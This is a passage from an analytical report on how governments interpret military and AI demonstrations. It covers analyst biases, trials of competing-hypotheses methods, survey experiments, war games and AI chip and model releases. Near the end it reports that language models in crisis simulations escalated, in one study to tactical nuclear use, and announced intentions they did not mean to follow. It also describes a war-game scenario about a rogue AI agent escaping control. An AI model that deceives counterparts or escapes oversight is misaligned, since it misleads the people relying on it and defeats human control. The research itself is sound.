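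The same habit could distort how either government interprets an AI demonstration. American officials vet military activities for their effect on diplomacy, so an American analyst may assume that a badly timed Chinese test was deliberate. Chinese analysts work for a government that can give orders to its companies, so they may assume that Washington approved an American company's release. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, advises analysts to state their assumptions about another country's interests and usual practices, then ask whether different assumptions would change the conclusion.

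Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to discount the rest. Gathering more evidence doesn't necessarily correct it, and may only make people surer of themselves. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of past races, first with 5 pieces of information and then with 10, 20 and 40. Their predictions were no more accurate with 40 pieces than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily.

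People also see plans where there are only coincidences. During the Second World War, Londoners thought they saw a pattern in where German bombs fell, and some chose where to live based on it. Researchers found after the war that the hits were close to random. Heuer adds that observers tend to see central planning behind whatever a foreign government does, and to overestimate how much of it concerns them. Robert Gates may have done this when he concluded that the PLA had meant the J-20's flight as a message to him, though he may have been right.

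Finally, vivid evidence, such as a film or an eyewitness's story, tends to outweigh better evidence that is dull. A thirty-second video of drones circling a target will probably impress a minister more than a table showing that state television airs a similar video every month, although the table is a better guide to why this one appeared.

### What leaders notice and what agencies notice

Presidents and ministers may not rely on the same evidence as the analysts who advise them. Yarhi-Milo tested this with about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three periods: the 1930s, when Britain was trying to work out what Nazi Germany wanted; the late 1970s, when the Carter administration's détente with the Soviet Union collapsed; and the last years of the Cold War under Reagan.

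Political leaders mostly judged a rival's intentions by their own theories and by vivid information, especially their impressions of foreign leaders they had met. They sometimes ignored costly signals. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came back from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan came to trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits. Intelligence agencies inferred a rival's intentions mainly from its weapons, which they had the staff and data to count.

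Neither habit was reliable. Chamberlain was disastrously wrong about Hitler, while Reagan was largely right about Gorbachev and, in Yarhi-Milo's account, saw the change sooner than the American agencies did. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the observers in all of them were British or American. Outsiders can't study Chinese observers in the same way because China keeps the relevant archives closed.

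If the pattern is general, a costly signal can fail because the rival's leader ignores it, trusting impressions from personal meetings more. With AI, agencies may also read too much into chips and data centres because they can count them.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed a method to counter some of these habits, especially confirmation bias. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the method into eight steps. The drone-swarm video from the earlier Bayesian example can illustrate them, again with invented evidence.

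The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. Here the hypotheses are the three readings of a demonstration. The analyst then lists the significant evidence, including assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. Next, they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. They work along the rows, one piece of evidence at a time, because someone who works down a column is likely to start with a favourite hypothesis and collect support for it.

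In current versions of the method, ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and only negative ratings count towards the total.

| Evidence | Deliberate signal | Routine test | Accidental disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State television aired the video during the summit | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| The factory booked the airspace before the summit had a date | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Procurement records show that the drones were due for trials that month | 0 | +2 | 0 |
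| A test unit flew the drones, not a front-line brigade | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| State television aired eleven similar videos in the past year, mostly in quiet weeks | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| The foreign ministry called the test routine and aimed at nobody | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−3** | **0** | **−3** |

The fourth step is to reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that doesn't discriminate between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The analyst can remove the foreign ministry's statement, because a government would say the same in all three cases. The broadcast on state television is strong evidence against an accident. The repeat rate and the choice of unit are the most useful evidence for distinguishing a signal from a routine test.

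In the fifth step, the analyst tentatively chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, because any number of facts can fit a false hypothesis, as the ministry's statement does. Here, a routine test has the least evidence against it.

The sixth step is to ask how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong. If the analyst had miscounted and such videos were rare, the rating for a signal in that row might rise to +1 and the rating for a routine test fall to −1. The totals would then be −2 for a signal and −1 for a routine test, so a routine test would still be the better explanation. If a front-line brigade had also flown the drones, the same change in the unit's row would bring the totals to −1 for a signal and −2 for a routine test, putting the signal ahead. The conclusion would therefore hold if the analyst had made one of these mistakes, but not both.

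The seventh step is to report how likely each hypothesis is, not only the leading one. The last is to name future events that would change the assessment, such as another video during the next summit or a diplomat mentioning the swarm in the talks.

The example also shows weaknesses in the method. The signal and accident hypotheses tie at −3, although state television very seldom airs anything by accident. The procurement records are good evidence for a routine test, but they don't affect the totals because they contradict none of the hypotheses. If the factory ran the whole trial, the airspace booking and the choice of unit may reflect the same fact, so the analyst may have counted it twice. The method also doesn't account for how common signals, routine tests and accidents are to begin with.

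The biggest weakness here is that the list of hypotheses, like the Bayesian example, leaves out the mixed case, a routine test whose footage somebody held until the summit. A fourth column for it would probably have no negative ratings either, so it would tie with the routine test. To separate the two, the analyst would need to know who at the station chose the date.

### Trials with working analysts

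American and British agencies teach the method, which analysts call ACH. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law requiring American agencies to use structured techniques of this general kind. An American government manual calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data, but it cites no evidence for this, and very little existed at the time.

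An early test by the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, used a real puzzle about intent. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 people to work out the cause of the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, which the US Navy first blamed on a sailor and later could not explain. Participants gave more weight to evidence that supported what they already thought. ACH reduced this bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, partly because they had shown less bias to begin with.

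Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. On average, the analysts were 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned half to get a half-day of training in ACH and use it, and left the others to work as they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, from 5 to 45 per cent of the population, and had 12 facts about the prisoner, such as which languages he spoke. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so they could calculate the answer with Bayes' theorem. The prisoner had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a 31 per cent chance of belonging to the next most likely tribe.

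| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of how useful each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Training made no measurable difference to accuracy, and both groups did only slightly better than the one in four expected from guessing. The ACH group was more careful about which facts mattered but largely ignored the sizes of the tribes, which mattered because the smallest tribe fitted the facts about as well as the Conda did. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and only one applied the ratings consistently. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it uses all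 the evidence. A British defence intelligence handbook departs from Heuer in much the same way but still calls the method ACH.

Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH is unlikely to do better on real problems, which are messier. That doesn't quite follow, because the task supplied all four hypotheses and so could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. This is probably its most useful contribution to a case like the swarm video. With 25 people in each group, the trial could also have been too small to detect a small benefit.

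The 50 analysts then estimated the probability that the prisoner belonged to each of the four tribes. Each analyst's estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. The ACH group was much better at rating which facts were useful, but its estimates were no more accurate.

Two simple corrections improved accuracy more than the training did. Mandel, Dhami and a colleague first adjusted each analyst's figures so that they added up to 100. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent add up to 120, so each loses five points. This cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and most of the gain from averaging came with groups of just two or three. Some of that gain was purely mathematical, since averaging also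 brought random numbers closer to the right answers. But averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the answers came from analysts.

Martha Whitesmith, a British researcher, tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to Britain's intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. She looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which people give information too much or too little weight because of when they received it. ACH had no statistically significant effect on either, but the experiment was so small that it would have missed a medium-sized benefit more than half the time. Suspicion of deception had the largest effect on whether participants believed a piece of information.

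Working conditions may matter more than technique. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter from Whitesmith's book, pools earlier experiments and concludes that the influence of the order in which people receive information probably depends on how much of it there is, whether they must rely on memory and whether they will have to account for their judgement. A manager can change all three conditions, for instance by making sure that analysts have the earlier swarm videos in front of them.

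A later review of six experiments on ACH, co-written by Mandel, found little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, and recommended that agencies stop requiring the method. Several of the experiments were very small, so this evidence is weak, but there is even less evidence that ACH works. An agency would probably do well to keep the list of rival explanations and drop the scoring. In place of the scoring, Dhami and colleagues suggest better-tested methods, such as asking people how they would react if the same evidence pointed the other way, or teaching them Bayesian reasoning. In an earlier experiment, Mandel found that analysts made better probability judgements after learning to turn the problem into a diagram showing numbers of cases.

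### How accurate real forecasts are

Analysts seem to do better in their ordinary work than on the tribes task. Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former Canadian intelligence official, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, and their forecasts were well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely take place. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, especially when the forecast was difficult or important to policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the error afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme.

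This result is surprising for a profession best known for its failures, and it fits the suspicion that famous cases give a misleading picture. But it comes from analysts in one country who attached numbers to their forecasts, which may have made them more careful than most. The forecasts were also about events whose outcomes people could later check.

Judgements about what a demonstration meant usually have no known outcome to check them against. More than forty years after the Vela flash, nobody can confirm which of the two scientific panels was right. Analysts who never learn whether they were right about a rival's intentions can't correct themselves, even if they forecast elections well. An agency could partly solve this by attaching a checkable forecast to each interpretation. For example, an analyst who thinks the swarm video was a signal could estimate the chance that the rival's diplomats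 will mention the drones within a month, and one who thinks it was routine could estimate the chance of another video in a week without a summit. After a few years, the agency would know which analysts' interpretations to trust.

### AI as the analyst's tool

The 50 British analysts worked with pen and paper. Analysts now often use AI, and its early successes were in searching large amounts of data. Fortune (2024) described a project from long before the boom in generative AI, in which a Silicon Valley firm used AI on unclassified data about illegal Chinese fentanyl trafficking. It found twice as many companies as human analysts had found alone. A person can check each lead before anyone acts on it.

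*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a much more dangerous use of AI. The CNN story, published on 18 September, concerned a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode said American forces had planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

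The claim that reached the fleet came from a chatbot, according to Schuler's (2026) summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual format of a military intelligence report, which apparently made it look as if it had been through the normal checks.

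Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they looked at the intelligence behind the report and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

All four sources are anonymous. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report, says US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted. Still, the sources agree on the main facts, and boarding a Chinese ship by force during a war would have been a serious act whatever was on board.

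Analysts have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Beijing was furious, and Chinese leaders would probably have seen a forced boarding in 2026 as a repeat of that humiliation. But the 1993 dispute lasted weeks and ended with an inspection China had agreed to. In 2026 a single analyst's mistake got as far as a boarding party, and the finished report gave readers little reason to doubt it.

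Checks on AI output have not kept up with the use of AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. In the same war, according to The Decoder, the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note saying that one was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's main AI projects, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, which would leave fewer people able to verify targets.

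AI could also help with tasks that analysts do badly. A model could find every swarm video that state television has aired in five years, which would give the analyst the repeat rate. It could also apply the same rating rule to every piece of evidence, which only one of the 25 trained analysts did. But the trials also suggest a risk if analysts all consult the same chatbot. Averaging several people's judgements helps because they make different mistakes, but the chatbot may lead them all to the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A rival that knew which public sources the chatbot relied on could also plant false information in them.

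Chinese analysts face the same temptations, but foreign journalists would be much less likely to hear about it if a chatbot in Beijing misidentified the cargo of an American ship.

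## Experiments and war games: how people react to signals they cannot be sure of

Some researchers test how people react to a signal, while the trials of working analysts tested methods of judgement on puzzles with known answers. These researchers give people the same crisis, change one detail, such as what the sender gave up or risked by making a threat or whether a lost aircraft had a pilot, and compare the responses. This can show what caused a reaction, which archives rarely can. But participants are not responsible for a country, and most experimenters tell them outright that they are facing a threat, whereas in the J-20 case it was disputed whether there was one.

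### Whether costly signals persuade

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one of the four kinds of cost (sunk, tied-hands, installment or reducible), set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

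| Kind of cost | No cost (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost made the threat more believable by 0.85 points, and tying hands at a high cost added 0.46. The gain from installment costs was small enough to be chance. For these three types of signal, a low cost was no better than none, which Quek takes as support for Fearon's warning about half-hearted signals. Ratings fell slightly at the low cost, but that could also be chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the low and high levels.

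A cost of zero is the same whatever its kind, so the four ratings in the first column of numbers should be nearly equal, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in any row except the last, so people were reacting to the wording as well as to the cost. It is therefore safe to compare ratings within a row but not between rows. The reducible-cost version also said that X "gets back a value" if it fulfils its threat, and some readers may have taken this as a reward for going to war. The mechanism is meant to work by changing the sender's incentives, but real governments seldom recover their costs so neatly.

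Quek had earlier run signalling games, online and in a laboratory at MIT, in which players' choices affected their pay. As the theory predicts, senders randomly assigned a stronger resolve were more likely to pay for a signal. Contrary to the theory, receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid. A signal cost 2 on the same ten-point scale, which in theory was enough to separate determined senders from bluffers. Of the players who received a free threat, 51 per cent online and 56 per cent at MIT gave way.

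The games and the surveys agree more than they first appear to. In both, a sunk cost of 2 failed to persuade anyone. People may notice only costs that look large, without working out whether a bluffer would have accepted them. If officials do the same, a rival may never notice the cost of a carefully measured signal, such as a test on an awkward day.

Officials seem to resemble the public in how they judge signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both made a threat more credible to the politicians, as they did to ordinary Israelis. How much the politicians believed a signal varied a good deal with their general outlook on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience.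 In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public and found that scholars had exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

The sparse scenario is probably a bigger problem than the sample. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Ryan Brutger, Kertzer and three colleagues repeated several well-known survey experiments with more and less detail. Telling people that a situation was hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects. Quek gave Countries X and Z no context so that he could isolate each mechanism. His figures are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much a costly signal would influence someone who also had to think about Taiwan, an election and a recent spy balloon.

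### What the observer already believes

The worked example with the swarm video showed that two careful analysts can disagree because they began with different priors. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether a costly signal brings people with different priors closer together. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals polarised opinion.

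People can reason correctly from the same evidence and still become somewhat more polarised. Suppose that a concession is three times as likely from a peaceful rival as from a hostile one. An observer who gave peaceful intentions a probability of 0.5 should now say 0.75, while one who began at 0.1 should say 0.25. Both have become more trusting, but the gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.5. An observer who began at 0.9, however, should move only to about 0.96. If the most trusting people moved furthest, as Kertzer and colleagues found, Bayes' theorem can't fully explain the result. Those people were probably welcoming evidence that suited them, while the suspicious were finding reasons to discount it.

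This matters most for reassurance, which Yoder argues is already harder than making threats. An American promise to keep people in control of autonomous weapons would mainly impress those in Beijing who already thought Washington was restrained, and would have the least effect on the officials it was meant to calm.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matching experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). Their study is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on how Chinese people interpret American actions, though the participants were members of the public, not officials. Respondents in both countries showed signs of the security dilemma, and the signs were stronger in China.

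The researchers also asked people to take the other country's perspective, which diplomats often recommend as a cure. This changed what people wanted their governments to do, often in favour of escalation. Someone who imagines the crisis from the other capital may conclude that the other side is frightened or angry and about to act. Heuer's advice to ask how a foreign government sees its own interests may still produce a better assessment, though not necessarily a less alarming one.

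Government officials also interpret demonstrations in groups, which doesn't seem to improve their judgment. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information, including costly signals. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Wayne and two others ran three large experiments on biases that make people more hawkish, including intentionality bias, the tendency to see a deliberate act where there may have been an accident. Groups were as biased as individuals, having a leader made little difference, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

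Averaging the British analysts' estimates did help, probably because they had worked separately. People in a room hear each other's first impressions, and discussion won't correct a shared bias towards seeing intent. An agency could use both findings by collecting written estimates of what a demonstration meant before anyone discusses it.

In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a timed experiment with surveys and the texts of Cold War policymakers. They concluded that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while slower thought favours diplomacy. A minister with ten minutes to interpret a drone swarm is therefore more likely to want a show of strength than the same minister would be the next morning.

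### Judging a rival's machines

Most recent surveys about military AI measure what people think of their own side using it. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy a system had and measured support, trust and how much participants blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about their attitudes to military AI. These results help predict what a government's own public would tolerate, but they provide little evidence of how that government would interpret a rival's display.

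*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, reports experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants considered a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use nuclear weapons. In some versions an automated system would carry out the threat, which could make it more credible and make people more willing to back down. Handing the decision to a machine commits a leader to the threat, but it also removes the chance to stop, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress how dangerous that would be.

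Their result agrees with the theory that costly signals persuade, but it assumes that the observer believes the system exists and works as described. In practice, a government would learn of a rival's automated launch system from a speech or a leak and would have to decide whether it was real. The experiment therefore shows how much a state could gain by being believed, whether its claim was true or false.

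Machines can also make a signal weaker. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play crisis games that differed only in whether an adversary shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone escalated less, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding. No one had died, so the players felt less need to retaliate. Governments may therefore have more time to sort out an ambiguous clash between uncrewed systems than one that kills a pilot.

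*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports on a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. It concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because putting people at risk shows commitment. To signal resolve, players changed how much freedom they allowed their machines. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation.

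An opponent may well miss such a signal, because a drone under human control and one set to fire by itself look the same on radar until one of them fires. RAND's players could invent the signal, but a real adversary would need some way to observe a software setting. RAND also ran no matching game without autonomous systems, so the game can't show how much of the escalation was due to them. According to *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most writing on AI and war focuses on such risks and gives less attention to the bargaining advantages of processing more information.

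The observer may be relying on a machine too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who were tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants had to identify targets with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were somewhat better at judging when to rely on the algorithm, neither trusting it blindly nor dismissing it. That is encouraging, but the cadets were doing an exercise, while the analyst whose chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo had an admiral waiting for an answer.

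### Crisis games with people

War games, unlike surveys, can include an opponent who responds. In the 2010s the analyst Michael Swaine helped to organise a closed simulation of a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, with American and Chinese participants and funding from the US military. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks and harder to hit (Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*).

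Both readings fitted the facts, because a carrier that withdraws to a safer distance is both less provocative and better protected. An observer cannot tell from its position which of these the admiral wanted. The episode is a single anecdote from one of the organisers, with no comparison group. It is still unusually good evidence, because Chinese participants were interpreting an American move in real time and had no public to impress.

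RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises about AI crises, included a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different people. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack, while the government was struggling to identify who was responsible. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Retaliating against Beijing makes sense if it launched the attack, but is counterproductive if Beijing is also a victim and could help contain the agent.

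The Robot Insurgency players could at least agree that they needed better evidence. A country may face a similar problem if a model escapes a foreign company's control and attacks its computers. It would have to decide within days whether the attack was an accidental disclosure or a deliberate signal, with little evidence in the attack itself to distinguish the two.

Neither RAND nor Swaine could estimate how often players would react the same way again. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that most war games, including many that their designers call analytic, are run only a few times and don't control for differences between players. They add that games push players to act, whereas real governments often wait. A game may therefore exaggerate how quickly an ambiguous event leads to a response.

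*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used a much larger sample. Its 580 players faced the same crisis between nuclear-armed states in one of four versions. Some teams learned that they had a secret cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system. Others learned that their own system might be vulnerable to such a weapon. A third version included both pieces of information, and a fourth included neither.

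Teams that feared for their own command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, though many strategists would have predicted that they would. But their fear encouraged them to let commanders launch without further orders or to automate the launch, either of which raises the risk of an accident. Teams with the secret weapon were more worrying, because their confidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

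Schneider's players mostly held back when they were unsure and took risks when they were sure, which bears on the disagreement over whether uncertain leaders assume the worst, as Kreps expects, or hold back, as Patell and Guest think they may. The evidence is limited because the players were uncertain about a weakness in their own systems, not about whether a rival was three months from a decisive AI. They also could not find out whether their secret weapon would work, so their confidence was itself a kind of misreading. A successful private test of a hacking model might give the government that ran it the same kind of confidence.

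### When language models make the decisions

Since 2024 researchers have also simulated crises in which language models play the governments. The best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put five models of that period in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated at some point, even in games that began with no crisis. The one that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the later training in which people reward better answers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites other work in which models responded more aggressively than people did in military simulations.

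Those models are now several generations old. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that simple changes could reduce the effect a good deal. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and reran the neutral version of the game ten times for each change. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to be hard to restrain. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

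| Change to the game | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| A private note on balancing goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| A private note on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The least effective change was 50 words of advice that warned the model that adversaries might misinterpret its actions and new technologies, and told it to accompany novel capabilities with clear messages. This is roughly the lesson of the literature on signalling, but it hardly helped. Making the model write out how it would calm things down worked much better, and nuclear actions fell from roughly six across the ten unmodified games to none.

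The improvement partly shows that a model told to think about de-escalation will de-escalate. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved any of their aims, so a country that surrendered on the first day would have scored very well. They also tested only one model. Even so, a government that uses a model to suggest responses to a rival's test can make these changes for free, and it would be careless not to try them.

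More capable models haven't settled the matter. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had leading models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne found that the models sometimes announced intentions they did not mean to follow, and that threats provoked the other side more often than they made it comply. If people behaved the same way, costly signalling would risk starting a war.

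League and Dawson got a very different result with AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a bitter border dispute. In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

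League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in a game cause the escalation, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. But their third version resembles how an official might put a question. Someone who asks a model how to win a dispute will probably get a more warlike reading of a rival's test than someone who asks what the test meant.

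Models can also play the adversary against people, a use that NSI Cyber and Tech Center's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) evaluated in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. This would let a government rehearse far more crises than it could with human experts on the other side. But an essay in War on the Rocks argues that the value of a war game lies in human judgement under uncertainty. A model's idea of a country can be a poor substitute for that judgement. Elbaum and Panter describe a comparison of seven models in which the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, and some were far more aggressive than others in the same role. The Americans in Swaine's simulation learned something because real Chinese participants saw a threat in a carrier that was sailing away. A model trained largely on American writing about China might have reacted as the American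 team expected.

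## Observed AI releases: what rivals learned from models, chips and incidents

Unlike most participants in crisis experiments, observers of a new chip or model first have to work out whether its release was meant as a message. This problem arose on 29 August 2023, when Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, began selling the Mate 60 Pro. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was in China that week, and her department runs the export controls meant to keep chips like the phone's out of Huawei's reach.

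### A phone launched during a visit

Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, called the launch of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed. The China Project's *Huawei’s latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* suggested only that it might have been a veiled signal. According to *China's Huawei launches Mate 60 Pro smartphone with 5G chip breakthrough*, Chinese state media hailed the phone as a symbolic victory over American sanctions, and analysts doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The state media's praise is weak evidence that the launch was meant as a signal, because they would have celebrated the chip whenever it was released.

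Huawei was unusually quiet about the phone. Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reported that Huawei had earlier denied planning any 5G phones, launched this one without its usual teasers or event, and declined to give details of the processor. nextpit noted that Huawei's homepage mentioned neither the processor nor 5G. Huawei held a launch event on 25 September, the second anniversary of the return to China of Meng Wanzhou, its rotating chairwoman, whom Canada had detained in 2018 over American fraud charges. Observers hoped Huawei would explain the chip there, but PhoneArena's *Energized Huawei holds event in front of excited fans* reported that it did not.

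The silence has more than one possible explanation. The Chinese government may have wanted to send a muted message by letting foreigners find the chip for themselves, as they had found the J-20 in photographs. But a company under sanctions also has good reason to protect its supplier, and a launch would also lack preparation if somebody had brought the date forward. Huawei had launched its previous Mate phone on 6 September 2022, the day before Apple presented its new iPhones, so a late August launch was only about a week early. The most likely explanation is a routine product launch that somebody may have moved by a few days. If so, it is still unknown whether that person worked for Huawei or for the Chinese government.

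Outsiders settled the question of capability much faster, because they could buy the phone and take it apart. Within a day or so, the chip-analysis company TechInsights found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. Its report, *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, called this the first commercial use it had identified of such an advanced process by a Chinese factory without extreme ultraviolet machines. They print very fine circuits, and export controls keep them out of China.

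Global Voices (2023) reported that Huawei had asked TechInsights for the analysis to prove that the chip was homegrown. If so, the phone was a more deliberate demonstration than Huawei's silence suggested, and Huawei had enlisted a foreign company to vouch for it. But TechInsights described the launch as a "surprise announcement", which would be odd if Huawei had commissioned the analysis.

One phone could not show how many such chips SMIC could make, or what share of them were faulty. That September, Raimondo said the United States had no evidence of production "at scale". She was describing only what Washington knew, but a listener could easily have taken her statement as a claim about what SMIC could do.

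### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, that day, so it is easy to argue that Beijing staged the release.

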